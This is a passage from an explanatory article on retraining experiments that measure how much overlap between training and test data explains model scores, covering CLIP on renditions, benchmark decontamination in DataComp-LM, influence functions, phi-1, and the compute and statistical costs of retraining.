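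They then trained CLIP from scratch on three datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on several test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

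The model trained only on natural images scored less than half as high on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It did slightly better on natural images, so it wasn't worse in general. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, which could contribute to the difference. The second row avoids this problem because its training images come only from the two sorted sets, and accuracy on renditions still more than doubled.

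The experiment combines retraining with filtered evaluation sets. On the original rendition tests, which include some photographs, the natural-only model scored 21.98%. Without the filtering, a researcher would have overestimated the model's ability to recognize renditions.

### Why the two conclusions differ

The first study removed only images that closely resembled a test image. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, this method removes similar dog sketches but keeps most sketches of cats and chairs. When the team applied their new classifiers to the training set they had pruned for six tests at once, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. There were 16 million before pruning, so about three-quarters of the clearly recognizable renditions had remained.

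The two studies' measurements are compatible, since CLIP needs few near copies of the test sketches to do well but relies heavily on having seen images in similar styles. However, the second study undermines the first one's conclusion that scale and diversity had taught CLIP to generalize far beyond its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say their new results challenge their earlier paper, which had already warned that sketches of other objects remained in the training data and that it didn't measure true OOD performance.

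The first paper also left open whether CLIP could learn to recognize sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied similar questions by training CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles and classes. CLIP needed diverse training styles both to recognize objects in a completely new style and to recognize new classes in a partly familiar one. Recognizing new classes in a partly familiar style could be the harder task when the training data included a poorly chosen subset of images in that style.

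### Removing test questions from text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with language models. The researchers searched their web text for questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They flagged pages that contained a question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. They then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

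Deleting the copies didn't lower accuracy. The retrained model scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for a model trained without the deletions, and 78.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 77.9%. The deleted copies therefore probably contributed little to the original scores. Paraphrased questions may still have had an effect, since this search would miss them.

Two later studies retrained models to check whether test overlap explained the success of a method for selecting training data. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which made up between 0.14% and 0.19% of the data. After training on 119 billion tokens, models using its selection method still beat a baseline whose overlap had not been removed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed overlap from both the training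 data and the test, and its selection method still beat random selection. These results support a ranking of datasets, but overlap can raise every score without changing the ranking.

Developers can also remove overlap before they train a model. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, scanned all their training data for benchmark questions and found a highest contamination rate of 0.026% of documents. Removing overlap before training requires no second training run, but without a model trained on the unfiltered data, nobody can measure how much the overlap would have mattered. The developers acknowledge that their search doesn't find paraphrased or translated questions.

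### When similar text isn't the text that matters

The result of any removal experiment depends on the measure of similarity. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took passages that a model could complete word for word, removed all training sequences that shared a run of $n$ words with them, and retrained the model from scratch at sizes from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The new models could still complete some of the passages. In some cases shorter overlaps remained in the data, and in others the text was easy to predict, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

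Training data can also matter without closely resembling the test. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models learn 15 grammatical phenomena. They tested whether a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to set aside training sentences that directly contained it, then searched the rest for those that most supported the model's preferences.

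To find them, they used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. If $f$ measures the model's performance on the grammatical test, $\hat\theta$ denotes its trained parameters and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without sentence $i$, the estimate is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

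Here $N$ is the number of training sentences, $q$ is the gradient of $f$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on sentence $i$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss. The formula doesn't reliably predict the effect of retraining neural networks, so Dai and colleagues used a normalized version only to rank the sentences, then retrained the models to check the result.

They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences for each phenomenon, about 2.5% of the data. As a control, they removed the same number of random sentences, with matching lengths and similar word frequencies. For every phenomenon, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did, by 3.2 to 44.4 points (median about 12). The largest drops were generally for phenomena that the models had not learned well in the first place.

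Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary harmed performance less, so an experimenter who defined similarity by shared words would have underestimated how much the models depended on particular training data.

### Retraining only the last stage

Researchers can avoid most of the computation of retraining by changing only the fine-tuning data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, an early example, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned phi-1, a small programming model, on 879,500 synthetic Python exercises. This raised its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 29% to 50.6%. To check whether the exercises were too similar to the test problems, the team removed the most similar ones and repeated the fine-tuning.

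A search for 13 shared words found matches for only four test problems, all false alarms. The team therefore compared the code's syntax and used vectors from a language model to compare its meaning. The table shows the results for the strictest and loosest definitions of a similar exercise. StarCoder is a larger model from other developers, who didn't have these exercises.

| Exercises removed | Test problems | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder |
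|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 (5%) | 71 with a similar exercise | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| | 93 others | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| | All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 354,000 (40%) | 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| | 48 others | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| | All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Phi-1 scored almost 55 points higher on problems that resembled a training exercise than on the others. Retraining it without the similar exercises lowered its score on the similar problems by only seven points, which suggests that memorization explains little of the gap. The retrained model solved five fewer of those problems and five more of the others. StarCoder also did much better on the similar problems, so they must be easier.

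When Gunasekar and colleagues retrained phi-1 without the 40% of exercises most similar to the test problems, it scored 5.5 points lower but kept about three-quarters of its gain from fine-tuning. They compared this result with StarCoder instead of with a phi-1 trained on a random 60% of the exercises, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing similar exercises and how much from having fewer of them.

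The team left the pretraining data unchanged, so phi-1 may have learned from similar problems in that data. The experiment is therefore evidence about the gain from fine-tuning, but not about everything phi-1 had learned. The same limit applies to testing a pretrained model fine-tuned on VQA-CP, since its pretraining data may include the combinations that VQA-CP withholds.

Researchers can test a claim about a fine-tuning dataset or method by changing only the fine-tuning data, but to test a claim about where a pretrained model's ability came from, they also have to remove the relevant data from pretraining.

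### What retraining costs

The published figures for training compute vary enormously with model size and the stage of training. An A100 or H100 hour is one hour on a single Nvidia chip of that type, and the H100 is newer and faster.

| Training | Reported compute |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning phi-1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 7 hours on eight A100s, or 56 A100 hours |
| Pretraining phi-1 | Under four days on eight A100s, or about 770 A100 hours |
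| About 28 CLIP models for the study of renditions | About 8,000 A100 hours |
| DataComp-LM's smallest model (412 million parameters) | 26 H100 hours |
| DataComp-LM's model for the overlap test (6.9 billion parameters) | 7,300 H100 hours |

Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is now the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 63 times as many as DataComp-LM's overlap test. At the same speed, one retraining would take about 460,000 H100 hours, and the random control would take another 460,000.

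Scores also vary by chance from one training run to another. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and researchers train $k$ independent models for each condition, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}.$$

If the standard deviation between training runs, $\sigma$, were 0.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be 0.7 points with one run per condition and 0.3 points with five. Li and colleagues say they couldn't sufficiently explore this variation. Their gain of 0.9 points on MMLU could therefore be due to chance, and chance could also have hidden a small loss. The difference of almost 22 points between the CLIP models is much too large for variation between runs to matter. Retraining is more worthwhile when researchers expect a large effect, because they need fewer runs to detect it.

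Dai and colleagues reduced the noise by giving both models in each comparison the same initial parameters and data order, and repeated the comparison with five different initializations. This was feasible because their models had only about 67 million parameters.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the compute needed for retraining by running many experiments within a single pretraining run. One experiment added test questions to the training data, repeating each group of questions a different number of times. This approach works only if the experiments don't interfere with one another and the groups of questions are comparable. The paper reports a lasting effect for the largest and smallest numbers of repetitions but not for those in between, and suggests that differences between the groups may have caused this odd pattern.

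### Do the results apply to larger or closed models?

Because of these costs, researchers usually retrain small models and hope that the results hold for larger ones. Some evidence supports this. In the CLIP experiments, the relative loss on renditions was stable between 4 million and 57 million training images. In DataComp-LM, the scores of ten methods for selecting training data had a correlation of 0.84 between models with 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters. That correlation shows that small models can help identify good datasets, but it doesn't show that large models depend on the same examples.

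Memorization seems to change with model size. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reversed the usual removal experiment by adding test questions to the pretraining data. Larger models had memorized more after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning they turned the leaked questions into more general ability. Timing also mattered, since the score inflation could shrink to almost nothing after another 25 billion tokens of clean pretraining. A small model's result may therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of the same overlap on a large one.

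Outsiders can't run the experiment on a closed model because they can't remove examples from data they don't have. They can retrain a similar model on open data, but even models of the same design can score differently. OpenAI's original CLIP and the version trained on LAION-400M score almost the same on ImageNet (63.38% and 62.94%). On ImageNet-Sketch, they score 42.32% and 49.39%, a larger difference than the one caused by removing 8.3 million similar images from LAION.
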